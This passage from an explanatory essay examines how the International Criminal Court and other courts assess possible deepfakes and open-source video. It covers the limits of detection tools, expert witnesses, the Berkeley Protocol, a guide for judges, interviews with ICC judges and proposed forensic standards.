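One of her reasons is that platforms compress videos and change their metadata, which can destroy the traces the software looks for. She adds that detectors do worse on languages other than English, noisy sound and grainy pictures, all of which are common in war footage. Developers had mostly optimised them for faces, so they were worse at noticing a doctored building or a weapon added to a civilian street. Partial edits are also hard to detect, because a forger may change only a few frames or the voice-over.

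Detection software can miss a forgery made with a method that its developers had never seen, so finding no manipulation does not prove that a recording is authentic. This is why the forensic experts whom WITNESS consulted about the Sudanese recordings could not call them authentic.

Detection software is more suitable for triage than for deciding whether a video is fake. Suppose investigators have 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. Their detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real videos. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 real videos, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged videos will be fake. Analysts can then concentrate on 585 videos instead of 10,000. But if the investigators treated each flag as a verdict, they would throw away 495 genuine videos. They would also miss the 10 fakes that the detector didn't flag, possibly the most convincing ones.

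Vazquez Llorente's accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. She reported that detectors of fake speech did about as well as people unless developers had trained them on a particular speaker. A detector built around President Zelenskyy's face, voice and gestures could reach 99 per cent accuracy, according to research from 2022. That approach could help with a leaked recording of a famous commander, but would hardly help with one of an unknown soldier. She also warned that collecting people's biometric data could endanger them if it reached a hostile government.

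Later tests support her caution. Chandra and colleagues, in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), collected deepfakes that circulated online in 2024 and tested existing detectors on them. On a standard measure of how well a tool separates real from fake, open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older test collections, depending on the medium. Commercial products did better but did not match human forensic analysts. These results show that a tool's accuracy on its vendor's own test files may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a clip from a messaging app. The figures do not describe the best tools of late 2026, because both fakes and detectors have changed since the tests.

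In 2025, WITNESS published the TRIED benchmark, a framework for judging detection tools rather than a ranking of them. Its criteria include whether people can understand a tool's results and whether the tool works in their language and circumstances. These criteria matter in court too, because a judge can do little with a score of 87 per cent if nobody can explain how the tool produced it.

Vazquez Llorente doubted that the International Criminal Court could build and maintain its own detectors. She recommended partnerships with leading companies, noting that the prosecutor's office already worked with Microsoft. But the Court could lose access to a detector it rents from an American company, possibly in the middle of a trial. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him.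 Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the Court, but later that year the Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European open-source product.

### What OpenAI and Meta told the rule-makers

At its October 2026 meeting in Boston, the US rules committee heard from AI companies. Shira Anderson of OpenAI did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in future. Brinsa reports her saying that each company uses its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to verify content. She expected watermarks to improve but never to become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, told the committee that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media, and that such output takes little time or money to make.

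Norder's point about people agrees with the experiment in which participants did slightly worse than chance. Anderson's forecast about software is harder to assess. She is a policy counsel, and both speakers have worked on C2PA credentials, which look more attractive if detection is hopeless. Brinsa takes the testimony as honest but calls it "a prediction, not a proof", and notes that the panel included other experts, such as Farid. Even if Anderson is right about images made entirely by AI, examiners can still find other problems, such as shadows that fall in the wrong direction or a building that did not exist on the supposed date.

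According to Government Technology, Farid has proposed that AI companies store a hash or fingerprint of every image they generate, so that a court could ask OpenAI or Midjourney whether an image was theirs. A match would be powerful evidence of fabrication, but failing to find one would prove very little, because the forger might have used another company's model or run an open one on a private computer. An ordinary hash would also stop matching once a messaging app compressed the picture, so the companies would need fingerprints that survive such changes.

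Proving that something is fake can be as hard as proving that it is real. In New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution, a jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) presents the acquittal as a sign of how difficult it is to prove that AI generated something. The acquittal is weak evidence of that, since juries acquit for many reasons. Still, when making a deepfake is the crime, the state must prove fabrication beyond reasonable doubt, and a detector's probability score is unlikely to be enough.

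### Experts and trained judges

If software cannot give conclusive answers, somebody has to interpret its results. The ICC's Registry, which handles the Court's administration, keeps a roster of expert witnesses. Vazquez Llorente wants it to include people who understand media synthesis and can explain digital signatures, C2PA and detection methods in court. She also wants governments, companies and bodies such as Justice Rapid Response, which deploys specialists to international investigations, to lend the Court their experts.

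Such an expert could testify that the shelling video's compression is normal for the messaging app, so the missing metadata is no sign of forgery, or that the shadows fit the time of the strike. She usually could not testify that the video is certainly genuine. Joseph Pochron, a digital investigator, told a symposium in 2025 that the technology for tracking a deepfake's chain of custody was not yet ready, even for forensic investigators, Axios reported.

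Judges will therefore hear careful and sometimes conflicting opinions. De Arcos Tejerizo (2023) notes in *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* that the Rome Statute and the Court's Rules mention experts but set no specific criteria for assessing their testimony. This supports the view of Freeman and Vazquez Llorente (2021), who thought expert witnesses were crucial but not sufficient, because judges need to know enough to question the technology themselves. For example, a judge who knows that messaging apps routinely remove metadata will not need an expert to dismiss a challenge based only on missing metadata. Freeman and Vazquez Llorente also recommended training for the prosecution, the defence and victims' lawyers, and for the first responders and civil society groups who collect the material.

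Training judges helps less when the defence cannot examine the evidence properly. De Arcos Tejerizo warns that the expertise needed to access and analyse digital material may widen the gap between prosecution and defence at the ICC. Secondment could widen it further, because a government that lends a forensic analyst to the prosecutor strengthens one side. That government may also have its own interest in the conflict. Freeman and Vazquez Llorente wanted the Court's IT systems to be available to the defence and to victims' lawyers. Vazquez Llorente's 2024 article does not extend this proposal to detection tools, and the only partnership it mentions is with the prosecutor's office.

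The same inequality appears in domestic courts. Rebecca Delfino's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (2025) argues that fights over deepfakes may deepen it. Inequality also affects how parties use genuine footage. Digital Watch's *Report calls for new regulations as AI deepfakes threaten legal evidence* describes AI tools that clean up recordings or match surveillance clips with suspects, and warns of greater inequality if only some parties can afford them.

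In an ICC trial, the prosecutor usually has more investigators and better equipment than the accused, even if the accused once commanded an army. This complicates Vazquez Llorente's picture of powerful people dismissing the evidence of the powerless. A defendant can falsely call a video fake for free, but may need an expensive expert to expose a real forgery. Making deepfake challenges costly would deter some false claims, but it would most hurt defendants who face real forgeries.

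The Court's regulations already provide a partial remedy. They give all parties access to the Registry's list of experts and allow judges to have the parties instruct one expert jointly. For a disputed video, a joint expert would cost less than two rival reports, and the defence would help choose the questions. If the defence distrusted the answer, it would need money and the judges' permission to instruct another expert.

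## How should judges assess images and video found online?

A joint expert can only answer the questions that judges and lawyers think to ask. To ask good questions about a video from social media, they need to know how investigators find, save and check such material. Lawyers call it open source information, meaning information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request. The Berkeley Protocol sets standards for investigators who gather it, and a guide that Vazquez Llorente co-wrote in 2024 helps judges assess what investigators bring them.

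### What the Berkeley Protocol asks of investigators

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at Berkeley released an advance version of the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* in 2020 and the final edition in 2022. It covers investigations of international crimes and human rights violations. In *International Verification Standards for Open Source Videos* (2024), Alexa Koenig of the Center presents it as a set of minimum standards.

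Investigators should first decide what the investigation is for, since a criminal trial needs more careful records than a campaign report. They should also assess the risks to themselves and to the people in the footage. When they find a relevant video, they should save it with its web address, the time of collection and a hash, because the platform may remove the post the next day. They should then keep an untouched copy and document who handles it.

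People who verify a video examine where it came from, the technical data in the file and what it shows. Their report should explain their methods and any gaps, so that someone else can check the conclusions.

The Protocol does not bind any court, and ICC judges may admit a carelessly collected video or give little weight to one that an investigator collected perfectly. In 2021 Freeman and Vazquez Llorente praised the Protocol as an attempt to make technical matters understandable, but warned that such tools would be "of little value" unless everyone in the courtroom was prepared to use them. The warning came partly from within, since Freeman worked at the centre that had co-published the Protocol.

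### A guide for the people who decide

*Evaluating digital open source imagery* (McDermott Rees, Murray and colleagues, May 2024) is a guide for judges and fact-finding bodies who receive online material from a party, a human rights group or a journalist and must decide how much weight to give it. Its ten authors include Vazquez Llorente, Koenig and Freeman. In a blog post with the same title, Vazquez Llorente, Zarmsky and Murray explain that the guide builds on the Berkeley Protocol but does not teach people to investigate. For each technique, it explains the terms and the shortcomings.

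Some of the organisations behind the guide also submit online images and video as evidence, so they have an interest in judges trusting such material. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *New Guide Explores Issues around Open Source Evidence in Court* (2024) recounts that one of them brought a complaint against Russia before the UN Human Rights Committee in the month the guide appeared, over a 2019 attack on a Syrian hospital. The complaint relied partly on online video. However, a defence lawyer could use the guide's tests to attack such evidence.

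The first test is whether an image or video is authentic, and AI is only one reason it might not be. McDermott Rees and Koenig say the most common problem they have seen is misattribution, in which people post real footage with a false caption. Images that supposedly showed the war in Gaza came from Syria, Yemen, Egypt and Sweden. Staging is less common. In 2014 millions of people watched a video of a small boy appearing to rescue a girl under fire in Syria. Leading news organisations reported it as real, but a professional crew had filmed it in Malta.

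Judges should ask who filmed the video and who posted it, since these are often different people. The account may be anonymous or shared by several people, but its history can still be useful. The Malta film was the first video of its kind that the account had posted, which was odd because Syrian videographers tended to post frequently at the time. A new account is only a warning sign, though, because a frightened witness might also open one to post a single clip. Judges should also consider whether the source favours one side, because a partisan who films a real crime may cut out what happened just before it.

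Metadata can show when, where and on what device an image or video was made, unless the platform has removed it. It can also be wrong even when nobody meant to deceive. The guide describes a video with two creation dates. Researchers concluded that one was the date of filming and the other was the date somebody saved the file to a computer.

Investigators establish where an image or video was taken through geolocation, which means matching features in it to satellite images. Even ordinary objects, such as a tree, a lamppost and a fence, may be arranged in a way that fits only one street. To work out when it was taken, investigators look at shadows, weather and signs that change. They also run a reverse image search for earlier copies. A copy older than the claimed date disproves that date, but finding none proves much less, because search engines don't cover everything.

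Vazquez Llorente and colleagues put the most emphasis on corroboration. They want open source material to complement traditional evidence and not replace it.

They also say that inauthentic imagery may still have evidential value. Their post gives no examples, but several are possible. A video from Syria that is falsely captioned as Gaza may still be good evidence of a crime in Syria. If a militia leader circulated a deepfake of a massacre by the enemy to provoke revenge killings, the fake would be evidence of incitement. An altered picture can also lead investigators to the original. A judge who finds that an image is inauthentic should therefore still ask what else it could prove.

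### Testing the shelling video

In the earlier example, the bystander no longer has the phone that filmed the shell hitting the flats, and the messaging app has removed the metadata, but other evidence can still help the judges. A reverse image search finds no copy from before the day of the strike, which makes it less likely that the clip is older footage with a false caption. The friend who posted the clip still has the message it came in, so the video must be at least as old as that message. The friend can testify about the bystander, but did not see the shell land.

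Investigators match the balconies, a playground and a row of pylons to a satellite image, then measure a shadow. If a 10-metre lamppost casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, because the tangent of that angle is the post's height divided by the shadow's length. If the investigators know the date is 10 May, they can work out the time of day, using the shadow's direction to tell morning from afternoon. But they can't establish the date from the shadow, because the sun follows almost the same path in early August, and on 10 May every year.

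Generative AI weakens some of these checks. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions* points to video generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2, which appeared after the guide and can turn a still image into a moving scene. A forger could start with a photograph of the real building and produce a video of a fake strike in which every balcony is in the right place. Geolocation would then show that the video matches the street, but not that the strike happened.

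Evidence from outside the file is therefore more important. A satellite image from the next morning might show a hole in the right floor, and a stranger's video might show the same explosion from another street. A forger could copy damage already shown in the news, but would struggle to match it if the friend received the clip minutes after the strike, before anyone had published pictures.

Even then, the video proves only that a shell hit the flats, not who fired it or whether the commander gave the order. Research by Anne Hausknecht of the TRUE project, which McDermott Rees and colleagues cite, found that when national courts try international crimes, lawyers challenge what such footage shows about the accused's guilt much more often than its authenticity.

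### How judges and jurors reason

The TRUE researchers interviewed 12 ICC judges, 11 sitting and one recently retired, between October 2022 and March 2025. The Court normally has 18 judges. The researchers asked open questions about user-generated evidence, and two of them separately coded every transcript for common themes.

Almost all the judges wanted to know the source, which one of them called "the first port of call". They mostly used "bias" to mean the motives of whoever made the recording, for example a journalist's motives if he or she had written many articles against one side. Academics are more concerned with which crimes get filmed at all. Cameras rarely record sexual violence or torture in detention, for instance. One judge did raise a version of this problem, noting that fewer people have phones or electricity in Sudan than in Ukraine, and concluded that judges should adjust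 their expectations for each conflict.

The judges differed on how much a recording could prove by itself. One thought it "dangerous" to rely on a single item as direct evidence, while others expected video to show how a crime happened and who did it. Judges suggested calling experts on image manipulation, or the investigator who had geolocated a clip. Nobody has settled who qualifies as an expert on this material, and open source investigations are often group work, so it may be unclear who should testify.

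Nine of the 12 judges had heard of deepfakes before the study. The judges did not expect the deepfake defence to cause much trouble, and one explained that a lawyer would need a reasonable basis for claiming that evidence is a deepfake. Only one judge wanted new admissibility rules, which is consistent with Vazquez Llorente's preference for leaving the rules unchanged.

This confidence calls for caution because the judges were predicting their own behaviour, and the last interview took place before Veo 3 and Sora 2 came out. The interviewers also reassured one worried judge that it would be rather difficult to make a very convincing deepfake of the kind of video used in international trials, which may have influenced the answers that followed. Four judges said that deepfakes would have to be excluded, although no ICC rule specifically requires it. Excluding the militia leader's deepfake of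 a massacre would mean losing the evidence of incitement.

Actual judgments are better evidence of how the judges reason. In *Al Hassan*, a 2024 judgment about crimes in Timbuktu, the defence challenged several videos that nobody had formally authenticated. The judges found them reliable for four reasons. A witness recognised some of the locations, a geolocation expert independently identified the same places, another expert used metadata to show when the files were last modified, and authenticated videos showed similar scenes. This is close to what the guide recommends, though the judgment came only a month later and was probably not influenced by it.

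The judges were stricter in *Yekatom and Ngaïssona* in 2025. They refused to assume that the owner of a Facebook account had sent the messages from it, and required further proof of who wrote them. The same reasoning applies to a video, because a court can know which account posted it without knowing who filmed it.

The TRUE project also staged a fictional trial to see how jurors would treat open source evidence. According to *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence*, both the mock jurors and the judges recognised the limits of the material, wanted corroboration, considered whether the source was biased and thought expert testimony crucial. The chapter's abstract doesn't give the number of jurors, so it is hard to tell how widely the result applies. The abstract also describes what people say they consider, which may differ from what persuades them.

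### Does the ICC need forensic standards?

Quick (2026), in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC*, argues that the ICC has modernised its collection of evidence much faster than its authentication. The prosecutor's online portal, OTPLink, opened in May 2023 and had received more than 400,000 files by October 2024. The e-court Protocol asks for a chain of custody, but Quick objects that the Court's records mainly track where a file is in its systems, not what has happened to it.

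Quick wants the Court to adopt the Berkeley Protocol as a baseline and add forensic requirements. Investigators would log the source device, the time, the tools they used, their own identity and a SHA-256 hash. The Court would distinguish original files from edited versions and from copies compressed by a platform, and would score each item on how complete its documentation was. Open source investigators would have to describe their methods in enough detail for another investigator to repeat the work. A poorly documented file would still be admissible but would usually carry less weight, and investigators could explain why they had been unable to follow proper procedure.

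The demand for repeatable methods is convincing. Quick says courts have tended to judge open source investigations by the reputation of the organisation behind them. If outsiders could repeat the work, a small Sudanese group could earn the same trust as a famous one. The defence would benefit too, because it is hard to challenge a file without knowing how the prosecution got it.

Quick goes too far in arguing that a video without metadata or a traceable history is not probative because the Court cannot assess what it shows, where or when. Geolocation, shadows and witnesses can often establish these facts, and such methods helped to persuade the judges in *Al Hassan*. A documentation score also does not measure whether the events in a video are real, so a well-documented video of a staged killing would score higher than the real shelling video.

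Quick considers the standards' effect on victims and small organisations the most serious objection, and answers that the standards would not exclude their evidence. But if the shelling video is the main evidence against the commander, giving it very little weight could have the same result as excluding it. The guide's more flexible tests avoid this problem but leave more to the individual judge.

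The Court could use both approaches at different stages. It could require its own investigators, and expect professional organisations, to keep hashes and logs from the moment they receive a file, which would take them little extra work. Judges would use the guide's tests for everything that happened earlier, when the video was held by a bystander who knew nothing about hashes. This would also make Vazquez Llorente's "middle ground" of telling people what information to supply more specific.

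### Guidance from Leiden and Canada

*The Leiden Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence* are for lawyers preparing to submit evidence to an international court. They draw on past decisions and cover six categories of evidence, including videos, photographs and satellite images. They leave out social media posts because, although judges had admitted or relied on some, no chamber had explained what requirements such posts had to meet. The Leiden approach therefore shows lawyers what courts have accepted, but is less useful for new problems. The judges' guide can address those sooner because it did not have to wait for a ruling.

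The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published its *Guidance for Canadian Judges on Evaluating Digital Media Evidence* on 20 October 2026. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that it contains checklists for different uses of AI. If the prosecution had used AI to sharpen the shelling video, for example, Lee says a judge should ask for the original and find out whether the software added details that the camera never recorded.

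The Council also wants judges to ask who can vouch for the evidence. They should listen for careful phrases such as "I received this video from another person", which is what the friend would have to say. If no witness can vouch for a video, it may carry less weight, but it is not necessarily inadmissible. The Council and the judges' guide largely agree on this point.

The Canadian advice on deepfake claims would need adapting for war crimes cases. A party who alleges fakery needs some support, and in *R. v. Medow* (2025) an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage. But the Council's examples of support include missing originals and gaps in a file's history. Those may be suspicious in footage that the police have held from the start, but they are normal in civilians' war clips, as are the facts on Capra's list for the American draft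 rule.

### Have the protocols caught up with AI?

Both editions of the Berkeley Protocol appeared before ChatGPT, and its publishers have not yet revised it for generative AI. In the *Call for Feedback*, UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center and the organisation InterJust, in cooperation with OHCHR, invite users to report where the Protocol falls short. The questions about AI concern investigators' use of it in their own work, not how to recognise other people's fakes. The answers will inform "future guidance", but the Center has not promised a new edition or given a date.

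The ICC's e-court Protocol does not appear to have been revised for AI either. In 2021 Freeman and Vazquez Llorente recommended that a committee from all parts of the Court, with outside members, review it regularly. Quick criticised the protocol five years later. It is older than both OTPLink and the AI tools that the prosecutor's office uses to sort incoming material.
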